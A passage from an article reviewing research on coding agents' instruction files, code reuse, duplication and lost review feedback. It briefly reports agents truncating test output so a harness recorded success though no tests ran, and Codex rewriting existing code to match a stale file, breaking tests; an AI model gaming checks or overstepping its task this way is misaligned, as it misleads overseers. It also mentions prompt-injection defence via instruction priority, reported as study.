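The evidence that instruction files help agents follow conventions is much clearer. In Gloaguen and colleagues' tasks, agents used `uv`, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested an arbitrary rule that every new or changed function must begin with the comment `// @tracked`. The comment appeared in none of 1,669 functions when agents had no instruction file, and in about two thirds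 of functions in the main experiment when they had one.

Tests of the finished code would not detect a difference like that, so the flat success rates are not a reason to delete the file if a team wants its conventions followed. The rates are, however, evidence against the idea that a general description of the project makes the agent a better programmer.

### What to include

The most useful rules are those an agent would otherwise break and can't easily find elsewhere. Anthropic recommends adding a rule when the agent repeats a mistake or when a code review catches something the agent should have known about the project. Both unwritten rules in the export example came up in a review, so they belong in the file.

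An overview of the project's folders is a weaker candidate for the file. Gloaguen and colleagues found that instruction files, most of which contained an overview, did not meaningfully reduce the number of steps agents took before first opening a file that the real fix had changed. This is probably because the overview repeats what the agent can already read. When the researchers deleted all other documentation, model-written files raised success by an average of 2.7% and did better than the developers' files. A project with no other documentation may therefore benefit from an overview.

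dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, compiled a catalogue of six common mistakes from 14 articles and documentation pages. They then looked for the mistakes in the instruction files of 100 popular projects. The table gives the number of files with each mistake, leaving out detections that a manual check rejected.

| Mistake | Meaning | Files |
|---|---|---|
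| Lint leakage | Repeats rules that a linter or formatter already enforces | 58 |
| Context bloat | Has 200 lines or more | 42 |
| Skill leakage | Gives detailed steps for rare tasks in a file that loads every time | 29 |
| Init fossilization | Nobody has revised the generated file | 24 |
| Conflicting instructions | Contains rules that contradict each other | 16 |
| Blind reference | Points to another document without explaining what it is for | 14 |

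One project's file specified two different folders for new components. Another, for a tool that sets up virtual machines, included a five-step procedure for adding an operating system, which few tasks would need. The count of unrevised files is only a rough guide because it includes every file with a single commit, even any that a person wrote by hand.

The catalogue records what experienced users advise against. Dos Santos and colleagues ran no agents, so the counts measure how common the practices are but not how much damage they do. The advice on linting is sensible anyway, because a linter, unlike a model, applies a formatting rule every time. The advice on length has less support, as McMillan's results below show.

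How a rule is worded matters too, at least for anyone who has to judge whether the agent followed it. Suppose that the company in the example turns the reviewer's comment about the outside library into this rule:

> Avoid unnecessary dependencies.

The agent could install the library again and still satisfy the rule, since it needed some way to handle very large exports. A better version leaves less room for that:

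> Do not add a package to `requirements.txt` unless the task names it, because we have to keep every extra package up to date. Write CSV exports with Python's built-in `csv` module, one row at a time if they are large. If that is not enough, stop and ask.

A reviewer can now check whether `requirements.txt` gained a package and whether the task named it. A script could do the first check. The new version also covers the situation in which the agent went wrong and gives the agent something to do when the rule blocks its work.

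The last sentence of the rule gives a reason, but Zarzycki found that 74.0% of directives had none. A reason might help an agent apply a rule to a case its author didn't foresee, though Zarzycki considers it an open question how reasons affect agents. Vague directives seem to be less common, at 3.5% of the total, but 40.5% of projects had at least one.

### How long to make it and how to arrange it

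Advice on length and layout is plentiful. Anthropic's documentation suggests staying under 200 lines, for example, on the grounds that longer files reduce adherence. McMillan's study is a direct test of such advice. It covers 1,650 Claude Code sessions on two TypeScript projects, most of them with the model Sonnet 4.6, and a script checked each function for the `// @tracked` comment. The main experiment varied four features of the instruction files:

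| Feature | Versions compared | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | Top, one quarter down, middle, three quarters down, end | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | CLAUDE.md alone; with AGENTS.md; with AGENTS.md and two more files in subfolders | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
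| Contradictory rule in a second file | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of the four factors had a statistically detectable effect on compliance. McMillan estimated that the study had at least a 98% chance of detecting a 15-point change from any of them. For a 10-point change, the chance was 99% for position and for contradiction, 82% for the number of files and 70% for length.

A Bayesian analysis, which can measure support for the absence of an effect, favoured no effect by about ten to one for length and nearly twenty to one for contradiction. Position and the number of files have no such support. McMillan's claim that the design rules out effects above about six points for these two seems too strong. Compliance was 5.9 points lower with the rule at the end of the file than at the top, with a margin of error of 5.9 points either way, so the true drop could be almost 12 points.

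There is therefore little reason to worry about the layout of a file of up to 500 lines, though putting the most important rule first takes no extra effort and might help slightly. Gloaguen and colleagues also found no clear link between a file's length and either success or cost. McMillan's result may not carry over to files with many demanding rules, because McMillan scored a single trivial rule, and a long file in a real project often contains dozens that the agent has to apply at once.

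Contradictions are worth removing. McMillan found that they had no measurable effect but tested only one, and Anthropic warns in its documentation that Claude may pick arbitrarily between two conflicting rules. Contradictions are more common in long files. In the catalogue by dos Santos and colleagues, 81% of the files with conflicting instructions had at least 200 lines. This is perhaps the best practical reason to keep the file short, since people have to maintain it.

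In McMillan's experiment, the task and how far the session had progressed affected compliance more than the file's layout did. Agents added the comment to 71.3% of functions when building an analytics page but only 45.1% when reorganising an existing sidebar. The odds of compliance also fell by 5.6% on average with each further function in a session. This decline was uneven and was absent in one of the three tasks long enough to show it, and McMillan noticed it only while analysing the data. In sessions with at least one omission, the first typically came at the fourth function. The agent had the rule throughout, so rearranging the file is unlikely to prevent these omissions.

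### Whether to let a model write it

Most coding agents have a command, usually `/init`, that inspects the project and drafts an instruction file. Zarzycki found traces of such a command in the instructions of 15.8% of projects. This is probably an undercount, because some tools leave no recognisable text.

The evidence for using the draft unedited is poor. Besides the weak results above, Gloaguen and colleagues found that files written by stronger models were no better overall than files written by weaker ones. They also swapped the prompts that Codex and Claude Code use to generate the file, and neither prompt was consistently better. They recommend leaving out model-written files for now.

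A generated file might do more good if it concentrated on obligations. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, present RepoNorm, a system that derives a project's conventions from the repository before any task begins. It works in four steps:

1. It reads the contribution guide, configuration files and automated workflows, and extracts each written rule together with where and when it applies.
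2. It looks for unwritten conventions by spotting a pattern in the code, stating it as a hypothesis and checking it against other code.
3. It verifies each candidate against the evidence, including the version history where that helps, and accepts it, rejects it or sets it aside for review.
4. It writes the accepted rules into a set of pages arranged by folder, so that an agent can look up the ones for the files it is changing.

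The second step is the hardest. In Jinja, a Python library for filling in templates, functions that pick an item from a list, such as `first`, `last` and `max`, return a special "undefined" value when the list is empty. RepoNorm limits the rule to these functions. Without this check, it might have given the agent the plausible but wrong rule that every function that reduces a list to one value does the same. For an empty list, `sum` returns its starting value, normally zero, and `join` returns an empty string.

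He, Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 121 tasks from six Python projects, with three inexpensive models. They scored contribution requirements, such as adding tests or a changelog entry, separately from conventions about how the code behaves. Each cell in the table gives the result without RepoNorm and then with it:

| Measure | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
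|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with contribution requirements | 33.8% → 49.2% | 32.2% → 43.4% | 25.3% → 33.3% |
| Compliance with behavioural conventions | 96.5% → 96.0% | 94.8% → 93.8% | 87.6% → 90.3% |
| Tasks that passed all functional tests | 59.5% → 68.6% | 44.6% → 52.1% | 30.6% → 36.4% |
| Tasks that passed the tests and met every convention | 3.3% → 8.3% | 2.5% → 5.0% | 0.8% → 1.7% |

RepoNorm clearly improved compliance with contribution requirements for all three models. The agents already followed most behavioural conventions without it, probably because code that ignores them tends not to work. Even with it, almost no solution met every requirement. More tasks passed the functional tests with RepoNorm, but the difference could be chance. The agents also used 34% more tokens and 25% more time.

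The researchers also gave the agents ordinary generated documentation of each project. Compliance with contribution requirements barely changed for two models and fell slightly for the third. This fits the finding that overviews have little effect, and suggests that a generated file should focus more on requirements than on describing the project.

A person still needs to review RepoNorm's output. A model judged 86% of a sample of 300 accepted rules to be correct in every detail. The accepted rules fully covered only 35 of the 160 conventions that the researchers identified as relevant to the tasks. A looser setting covered 84, but the share of correct rules fell to 75%. A maintainer could reasonably treat the looser list as suggestions and copy the good ones into the instruction file by hand, but nobody has tested that approach. The six projects were also fairly small.

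### Keeping it current

Four in five instruction sets in Zarzycki's census had changed since their creation, so most projects maintain them. But an edit may leave outdated rules in place, and agents follow those rules with surprising consistency.

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, by Xu and Wu, describes 40 small Python projects built with an instruction file that required one convention and existing code that always used another. For example, the file might require `print` where the code used Python's logging module. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of the choices between the two conventions.

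Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

Xu and Wu trace this to training. Developers train models to give instructions priority over tool output, so that text hidden in a web page or a file can't take control of an agent. The agent receives the instruction file as an instruction and the code as tool output, so it gives an outdated line in the file priority over the code that line once described.

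The proposed remedy is one sentence in the user's personal instruction file. It tells the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when the documentation and the code disagree, and to list every inconsistency in its final reply. With this sentence, the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. No agent rewrote existing code, every run passed the tests, and both agents reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs.

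The sentence can mislead the agent when the file is right and the code is outdated. The experiment couldn't reveal this drawback because the file was the outdated source in all 40 projects. If the company in the example had only recently adopted JSON errors, most of its code might still return plain sentences, and the fix would steer the agent towards the old form. A team in the middle of such a change should say in the rule that it replaces what the existing code does. That exception seems likely to work, but Xu and Wu did not test it.

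Outdated commands and file paths do less visible harm. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) took one real outdated line from each of three active projects: a test command, the location of some code, and a procedure for adding a component. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 tried to fix 22 bugs with the line left as it was, corrected or removed, in 732 runs altogether. They fixed nearly every bug in all three conditions.

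The outdated line still affected how the agents worked. They used the old path in 78 of 80 runs when the line gave the test command, in 55 of 80 when it gave the procedure, and in none when it gave the code location, which none of those tasks required. The old test command pointed to a folder that no longer existed, so it ran no tests. The agents had shortened its output in a way that made the harness record a success, and in 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs the first check of the fix tested nothing. Sonnet recovered every time, using about two extra tool calls per run.

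Correcting the line completely stopped agents from using the old path. Deleting it was less reliable, because in 20 of 80 runs with the procedure removed, agents guessed the old folder from the layout of the code. Sonnet needed as many tool calls with no test command as with the outdated one, because it had to work out how to run the tests. If time is short, the commands that every task uses are the ones to check first.

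Teams can't count on agents to do this maintenance unprompted. Mehtiyev and colleagues found that agents mentioned the outdated line in their final reply in only 21 of the 133 runs that used the old path, and they never edited the instruction file. Their task was to fix a bug, so they had no particular reason to. People had also overlooked these lines, one of which remained through 13 later edits to its file. Such a line is easiest to fix when the code moves, by searching the instruction file for the old path and correcting it in the same pull request.

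## Getting the agent to reuse code that already exists

A rule such as "use `format_date` for dates" prevents only one kind of duplicate. A project may have hundreds of helper functions, too many to write a rule for each, so the agent has to find most of them itself.

When an agent duplicates an existing function, either it never found the original, or it read the original and wrote its own anyway. Better search can only help in the first case. In the CSV export example, the session log would show whether the agent opened the file that defines `format_date` before it wrote `date_to_text`. Even if it hadn't opened that file, it was editing code a few lines from a call to `format_date`, so it had probably seen the name.

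An agent can miss an existing function because of how it searches. Rombaut found that eight of 13 harnesses leave the search to the model, which looks for words and patterns with general tools such as `grep`. A search for "date_to_text" won't find a function called `format_date`. In a large project, a search may instead return far too many matches. Sourcegraph's *Why coding agents fail in large codebases* gives the example of Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines. A search there for `allocate` returns hundreds of matches in tests, outdated code and helpers, as well as the code that does the allocating.

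### How RepoReuse measures reuse

Ma and colleagues built a benchmark, RepoReuse (September 2026), that separates the two causes. It has 75 chains of five revisions each, based on five established Python libraries. To score reuse, the researchers first had to decide which functions an agent ought to have reused. They automated this in four steps:

1. A program maps which functions in the project call which others.
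2. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, starts from an internal function and follows the map to collect a small group of related functions.
3. The same model writes a task that needs these functions, along with a reference solution that calls them. The task describes the behaviour wanted and never names the project's functions.
4. A program runs the reference solution to get the expected test results, and checks that it really calls the functions.

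The reuse targets are the existing functions that the reference solution calls. From the second revision onward, tasks average 1.9 targets from the original project and 2.4 that the agent wrote in earlier revisions. The request that opens each new session lists the targets the agent wrote and encourages it to reuse them.

The reuse rate is the share of targets that the agent's new code calls:

$$\text{reuse rate} = \frac{\text{targets that the new code calls}}{\text{all targets}}$$

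Recall is the share of targets that the agent read during the revision. Opening a single line of the function's body is enough to count:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{targets that the agent read}}{\text{all targets}}$$

The study calculates reuse rate and recall separately for the project's original functions and the agent's own earlier ones. Suppose a reference solution calls two original functions, `format_date` and `parse_range`, and two of the agent's own, `build_rows` and `write_export`. The agent reads `parse_range` and both of its own functions, but its new code calls only `parse_range` and `build_rows`. The reuse rate is 1/2 for each group, while recall is 1/2 for the original functions and 2/2 for the agent's own. The agent missed `format_date` because it never read it, but it read `write_export` and did not use it.

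The third measure, the duplicated-chain rate, covers what happens next. It applies the 80% test for re-implementation described earlier. If `write_export` calls five functions and the new code calls four of them instead of calling `write_export`, the agent has re-implemented it. The rate after revision *t* is:

$$D(t) = \frac{\text{chains with a re-implemented target in revisions } 1 \text{ to } t}{\text{all chains}}$$

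If one of four chains has its first re-implementation in revision 1, another has its first in revision 3, and the other two have none, the rate is 25% after revisions 1 and 2 and 50% after revision 3. The rate cannot fall because a chain stays in the count once it contains a duplicate.

### What agents read and what they reuse

Ma and colleagues tested four models in two harnesses, for a total of 3,000 revisions. The table gives averages over the eight combinations:

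| Measure | First revision | Fifth revision |
|---|---|---|
| Original functions read | 83.6% | 35.4% |
| Original functions reused | 64.5% | 61.2% |
| Agent's own earlier functions reused | 83.9% (second revision) | 69.1% |
| Chains with a re-implemented function | 13.8% | 50.8% |

The drop in reading had little effect on reuse. By the end, agents read less than half as many of the relevant original functions but called almost as many. The researchers suggest that agents picked up these calls from their own earlier code. If so, the drop matters mainly when a revision needs a function that the agent has not used before.

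The agent's failure to reuse its own functions is harder to explain. In every combination, the agent read at least 98.9% of these functions, averaged over the revisions, but left 14% to 33% of them unused. In one chain built on seaborn, a Python plotting library, the agent wrote a function in the fourth revision to centre a column of numbers within groups. The fifth task asked for summaries of centred values. The agent read its earlier function in full, then wrote the grouping and centring code again. Its version passed all ten tests but took up a 262-line file, while the reference solution called the existing function and took 68 lines.

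The agent may have had good reason to skip some of the functions. The reference solution is only one possible design, and a good alternative might not need every target. The agent's earlier function might also have been wrong, since the combinations passed every test in only 28–72% of revisions. The rules forbade changes to existing files, so an agent that found a bug in its earlier code had to write a new version. DeepSeek-v4.1-flash solved the most tasks and also reused the most of its own code, which would fit this second explanation. The study doesn't report how often agents skipped a function because it was wrong.

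The rise in the share of chains containing duplicated code is consistent with agents duplicating code at a steady rate rather than getting worse. If each revision had an independent 13.8% chance of adding a chain's first duplicate, 52% of chains would contain one after five revisions, almost exactly what the study found. Even at a steady rate, the copies accumulate, which is a problem for whoever maintains the project.

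RepoReuse may make reuse harder than it is in ordinary work. The researchers deleted the project's tests and version history so that agents couldn't find the answers there, but these might also have shown agents how a helper works. Duplication also varied by model. At the end, 25–33% of the chains by DeepSeek-v4.1-flash contained a duplicate, compared with 51–69% for the other three models.

### Giving the agent a list of existing functions

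The best evidence on remedies comes from a second experiment in the same study. Ma and colleagues ran Qwen3.7-plus in the OpenCode harness and varied how much information about its earlier work the request included. In the first setting, the request included none. In the second, it listed the model's earlier functions, with the location, inputs, return value and purpose of each. In the third, it included the complete source code of the model's earlier files. The files were in the project in all three settings.

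| Measure | Nothing | List of functions | Full source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own earlier functions reused | 30.0% | 67.8% | 29.2% |
| Original functions read | 55.5% | 35.1% | 38.5% |
| Original functions reused, fifth revision | 61.4% | 50.8% | 50.1% |
| Chains with a re-implemented function, fifth revision | 89.3% | 69.3% | 94.7% |
| Tests passed | 72.4% | 71.9% | 70.2% |

Giving the agent the list more than doubled its reuse of its own functions, while giving it the full source did not increase reuse. When it had the source, the agent tended to rewrite the logic instead of importing the function. Pasting a helper's code into a prompt may therefore produce a modified copy rather than a call to the helper.

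The list also had a drawback. Agents with it opened about half as many files as agents given nothing (13.5 against 27.7 per revision) and reused fewer of the project's original functions. With an average of 4.3 targets per revision, the reuse rates work out to about 2.6 functions reused with the list and 1.8 without it, so the list was still worthwhile. Its effect also faded, with reuse of the agent's own functions falling from 82.9% in the second revision to 58.9% in the fifth.

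These results are less certain than the size of the gap suggests. The experiment used only one model, Qwen3.7-plus, which was among the weakest at reuse and so had more room to improve than most. All three settings included a general instruction to find and reuse existing modules where it made sense, but only the list came with an extra sentence encouraging the agent to use the functions on it. The source code came under a note about file sizes. That encouragement could account for some of the list's advantage, but the study didn't test the list without it or the source code with it.

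The list covered only functions that the agent had written itself. A list of a project's established helpers would probably work in much the same way, though this is an extrapolation. It would differ from the folder overviews that did so little in Gloaguen and colleagues' tests, because it tells the agent what it can call. A team could start with the ten or twenty helpers that reviewers most often have to mention:

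> `format_date(value)` in `app/utils/dates.py` formats a date as text in the company's standard form. Use it wherever a date appears in output.
>
> This list is incomplete, so search the project before you write a helper that is not on it.

The last two sentences are meant to limit the loss of exploration, but nobody has tested whether they do. A script that builds the list from the code would also save people from updating it by hand.

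### Duplication when the agent builds the whole program

RepoReuse starts from well-organised libraries, while *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an agent has only its own code to build on. The benchmark has 36 problems, divided into 196 steps called checkpoints. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files. At later checkpoints it has to add support for more languages, searches based on code structure, and automatic fixes. At each checkpoint the agent gets the new specification and its existing code, but no earlier conversation and no tests.

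The study measures two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other lines in the program or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code:

$$\text{verbosity} = \frac{\text{lines that are duplicated, wasteful or both}}{\text{all lines}}$$

A program of 1,000 lines with 150 duplicated lines and 300 wasteful ones, of which 50 are both, has a verbosity of 0.40.

Erosion measures how far complexity has collected in a few large functions. Each function gets a mass, which combines its length in lines with its cyclomatic complexity (roughly, the number of separate paths through it, which grows with every condition and loop):

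$$\text{mass} = \text{complexity} \times \sqrt{\text{lines}}$$

Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. A function of 100 lines with a complexity of 16 has a mass of 160. Ten functions of 16 lines with a complexity of 4 have a mass of 16 each, or 160 together. A program made of these eleven functions has an erosion of 0.5.

Across 15 models, verbosity rose during 75.5% of runs and erosion rose during 77%. Nearly all of the increase in verbosity came from copying. Duplicated code grew by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3%. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the main function from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints. Seven command-line options each had the same pair of branches, and the agent never moved the shared logic into a helper.

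Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python projects. Average verbosity was 0.19 for these projects and 0.44 for the agents' programs, and average erosion was 0.34 for the projects and 0.68 for the agents' programs. The comparison is not quite fair, because people had reviewed and tidied many of the projects for years, while the agents wrote new programs from specifications with no reviewer. The researchers also report that the agents' code declined about five to seven times as fast as the human projects. That figure is less reliable, because each checkpoint adds a whole feature, while the gap between two sampled versions of a human project could be any size.

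Some newer models duplicate less code. On the benchmark's public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, GPT-6 Astra at its extra-high effort setting had a verbosity of 0.158 in late November 2026, below the average for human projects. Duplicates made up 1.9% of its lines, compared with 4.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.3% for Opus 4.7. Raising the effort setting doesn't reliably reduce duplication, which fell from 8.5% to 2.2% for Opus 5.5 but rose from 2.5% to 20.3% for GPT-6 Sol. Erosion for the models released since the paper ranges from about 0.47 to 0.79, well above the human average. The leaderboard gives one average per run, so you can't tell from it whether the newer models' code still declines from one checkpoint to the next.

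### Do agents duplicate more than people do?

People write duplicates too, and the evidence that agents are worse in real projects is thinner than the evidence from benchmarks. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' and people's pull requests to crewAI, a Python project, using 617 in total. A model turned each function into a list of numbers, with similar lists for functions that have similar purposes, even if their wording differs. Each pull request's score was the highest similarity between any function it added and any function already in the project. Agents' pull requests averaged 0.287 and people's averaged 0.153.

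The method may exaggerate this large gap. A pull request that adds ten functions has ten chances of a close match, so agents would score higher if they just added more functions. Similar code is also not always redundant. The study measured this in one project, with agents from 2025.

Reviewers in the study didn't seem bothered by the duplication. Across a wider set of Python projects, their comments on agents' pull requests were more often neutral or joyful, and less often angry, than their comments on people's. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers overlook the duplication. But the study did not check whether reviewers had noticed the duplicates, so the comments could equally mean that people are polite about code from a machine.

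Reviewers sometimes point out existing code. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, examined 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named something in the project outside the change. That figure is probably an undercount, because the program that looked for such names misses many of them. One comment told the contributor about `async_evaluate_dataframe`, a function that already existed in a file the pull request didn't touch. The odds of such a comment rose by about 35% for every tenfold increase in the number of code files, as one would expect if useful code is harder to find in a larger project. The pattern was similar for people's pull requests in the same projects, with no robust difference between the two, so needing to hear about existing code seems to be a normal part of working on a large project.

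The stronger reason for concern is that agents later have to work on the code they write. *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?* gave agents the same follow-up task in either agent-written or human-written code. Their success rate was 1 to 13 percentage points lower on the agent-written code, depending on the model. That code was also more verbose and complex, and the experiment doesn't isolate duplication as the cause of the lower success rate.

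### Other remedies and what the tests measured

Asking for better code makes the code better, but does little to stop the decline. Orlanski and colleagues tried a prompt that lists wasteful habits to avoid. Each cell gives the result with the plain prompt and then with the longer one:

| Model | Verbosity | Erosion | Checkpoints fully solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.46 → 0.31 | 0.64 → 0.42 | 11.2% → 11.2% |
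| GPT-5.4 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 10.7% → 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% |

Quality started higher but generally fell from checkpoint to checkpoint at about the same rate as before. GPT-5.4 was an exception, as its code improved over the run. A prompt that required a written plan first had a smaller effect on quality. With either prompt, fewer checkpoints passed every test in most cases, though a drop from 14.8% to 9.2% is only 11 checkpoints. For a team that cares mainly about duplication, a short paragraph of this kind is easy to add and probably worth having.

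It also helps if the existing code provides a clear path for the change. *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 combinations of model and setup on 21 small C++ projects, three of which were about reuse. Of the 23, 22 passed the one where the project already provided such a path, and none passed either of the other two. One of those two asked for filters typed as plain text, such as `status=open, priority=3`, in a project that already had code to interpret and check filters. A good solution would convert the text into the project's own form and pass it to that code, rather than take the tempting shortcut of writing a second interpreter.

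Three cases are too few to establish a general rate. The duplication check is also crude, because it looks for particular pieces of text, such as the name of a standard function that turns text into a number. The agents could read the project but not run anything. Still, the contrast suggests that agents readily reuse a function they can call as it is, but do so much less when they first have to adapt it or convert their data. Making a helper slightly more general may increase reuse more than reminding the agent about it.

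Companies most often sell better code search as the remedy, but the published tests of it don't measure reuse. In *Code Isn't Memory*, Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.7 in one harness with and without an index of the project's structure. With the index, the agent was much better at finding the right place to make a change and solved more tasks, at no extra cost. The comparison with a different harness, where the agent searched with `grep`, gave a weaker result: the agent with the index did no worse. Sourcegraph, which makes code-search tools, reports that its tools slightly lowered scores in projects of under 400,000 lines and raised them in projects of 400,000 to 2 million lines. Better search could plausibly reduce duplicates that arise because the agent never found the original, but it can't do much about an agent that reads a function and then rewrites it.

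Sung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Super Library Agent*, tested a more ambitious approach, in which the agent looks for duplicates after writing the code and merges them. Their system builds sets of related applications one at a time, with a shared library for the code they have in common. It works as follows:

1. A model writes a one-line summary of each function, class and module.
2. Another model reads the summaries and picks out pieces of code that do the same job, even if they look different.
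3. The agent merges duplicates within the new application, then moves code that several applications need into the shared library.
4. The agent replaces the old copies with calls to the library. It receives a record of what moved where, and a list of the code that called each old copy.

On sets of eight websites, verbosity fell from 0.160 to 0.099 compared with building each site separately, and the sites worked about as well. On code that reproduces AI research papers, verbosity fell by only 2%. When the researchers asked for a policy change across the websites, the edits added 256 lines with the shared library, 380 with a simpler library-building agent, and 936 without a library. The comparison with no library overstates the system's advantage, because that version had to make every change separately by design.

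A single project may benefit more from the individual parts than from the whole system. In the simpler agent, choosing candidates by their summaries produced a shared library of 815 lines, compared with 433 when choosing by numerical similarity, but the share of website tests passed was lower, at 73.0% instead of 76.1%. The full system, with the list of callers, reached 77.2%, so an agent asked to merge two functions should list every caller first. These results come from one model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, and from applications with no real users.

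Ordinary duplicate detectors are older and simpler. *Detecting Semantic Clones of Unseen Functionality* (2025) cites evidence from communications software that running one during development keeps new duplicates out. Many commercial tools can now run this check before a pull request merges. That evidence comes from code written by people, who often copy and paste. Huang and colleagues argue that agents more often write the same logic in different words, which such tools tend to miss. A detector would probably not match `date_to_text` with `format_date` if their few lines differ. It should do better with the repeated branches that Orlanski and colleagues describe.

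### Advice that nobody has tested

No published experiment appears to compare an agent that must search for existing code before it writes with one that need not. Practical advice often includes such a search, usually as part of a review after the code is written. For example, skills.sh's *simplify*, an installable set of instructions for coding agents, has the agent start three reviewers on its changes, one of which searches for existing helpers that could replace the new code. According to Anthropic, if a project has a set of instructions named `simplify` or `verify`, recent versions of Claude Code tell the model to run it just before each commit, unless only documentation or tests have changed. Neither source reports how many duplicates this removes.

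*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a related practice at OpenAI, on a product whose code Codex wrote entirely. The team first spent every Friday cleaning up poor code by hand, but found that this didn't keep pace. It then wrote down a few firm principles, including one to prefer shared packages to new helpers. Agents now look for violations in the background and open small pull requests to fix them. This is one team's account of its own product, with no comparison, though it is believable that manual cleanup didn't keep pace.

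### A procedure for new functions

Some steps in the following procedure have some evidence behind them, and the rest are common sense. Nobody has tested the procedure as a whole. It belongs in the instruction file, or in the request itself when a task is likely to need helper functions.

1. **Search.** Before writing a function, the agent searches for what the function would do as well as for likely names. Code that formats a date in Python usually calls `strftime`, so a search for that word finds `format_date` whatever its name. The agent also reads the code next to the place it is changing, which often calls the helper it needs.
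2. **List candidates.** The agent writes down the closest existing functions, with their locations and purposes, or states which searches found nothing. A reviewer can compare this with the tool-call log. The list should stay short, since the full source did nothing for reuse in Ma and colleagues' experiment.
3. **Justify any new function.** For each candidate it rejects, the agent gives a specific reason. If a candidate almost fits, the agent proposes a small change to it and lists the code that calls it.
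4. **Check for duplicates.** After the tests pass, a fresh session receives only the changes and looks for existing code that could replace each new function. A duplicate detector can run at the same point to catch plain copies.

A team could put the first three steps in AGENTS.md like this:

> Before you add a function, search by behaviour as well as by name for existing code that does the same job. In your final message, list the closest matches with their file paths and explain why you didn't use each one. If a match needs only a small change, propose that change instead of writing a new function.

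The third step is the one most likely to annoy people, and a team may want to exempt functions of a line or two that only one file uses. The step matters because agents often read a function and then rewrite it anyway, which more searching doesn't prevent. It also allows for cases where a new function is right. In the export example, `format_date` might later produce dates such as 05/12/2026, which are fine in a table, but most systems don't allow a slash in a file name. That would be a good reason for an agent to write `date_to_text`. If the agent gave it, the reviewer could decide whether to keep the second function or add a file-name option to the first.

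## Keeping review feedback in force through later revisions

An agent can undo a change it made in response to feedback even when the reviewer's comment is still in its context window. The next edit also depends on the new request, the current code and any plan the agent has been following.

### Four ways to undo a comment

In the CSV export example, the new session started without the reviewer's comments. But the agent could have stopped following the comments even if it had made every revision in one session and still had them.

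The simplest way for a later revision to undo review feedback is as a side effect of another change. The agent rewrites the function that produces the rows so that it can handle very large exports, and the dates no longer go through `format_date`. The agent was working on memory use and didn't recheck the dates.

The agent may also regenerate a whole file instead of editing it. If its original plan relied on the outside library, the new file can follow that plan and bring the library back. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests why a correction often doesn't last. The correction is in the conversation, but the plan, the choice of files and the half-finished code still reflect the earlier assumption, so the agent keeps repairing work built on that mistake.

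Two review comments can conflict. If one reviewer has ruled out outside libraries and a second asks for Excel files, the agent can't satisfy both, because Python has no built-in module that writes Excel files. If it picks one without asking, the other reviewer's feedback is lost.

Code written for an old requirement can also remain after the requirement changes. Suppose an early comment limited exports to 10,000 rows, and the request for very large exports replaced that limit. The agent rewrites the export but overlooks a stale check elsewhere that still rejects anything longer. The old comment also remains in the conversation, and nothing marks it as out of date.

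### How small risks add up

The numbers here are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose a reviewer has made ten comments, and each has a 0.95 chance of surviving a revision, independently of the others. The chances that all ten survive one revision and three revisions are:

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60 \qquad\qquad 0.95^{10 \times 3} = 0.95^{30} \approx 0.21$$

After three revisions, the agent would have undone 1.4 of the ten comments on average. To have a 90% chance of keeping all ten, it would need a 99.65% chance of keeping each comment at each revision.

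In practice, losses are not independent and probably come in clusters, because an agent that regenerates a file may undo the fixes for four comments at once. The chance of losing none is therefore probably higher than this calculation suggests. Even so, an agent that seems reliable on any one comment may still lose at least one from a page of them.

### Losing a correct fix within a single run

Agents sometimes undo correct work before a reviewer has seen it. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved the code after every step of an agent's run and later checked each version with tests that the agent never saw. In successful runs in the main experiments, a median of 35–60% of the steps came after the code was already correct. The agents spent most of those steps checking their work, but they also made further edits. The table covers all runs that reached a correct version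 at some point:

| Model and tasks | Stayed correct | Broke, then repaired | Broken at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Python | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Coder, nine languages | 82% | 10% | 8% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Python | 84% | 11% | 5% |
| Laguna-XS.2, nine languages | 61% | 31% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Python | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Seed-OSS, harder tasks | 79% | 17% | 4% |

Nobody had asked for a second revision in these runs. The losses are fairly rare, but a team that makes many revisions will encounter them.

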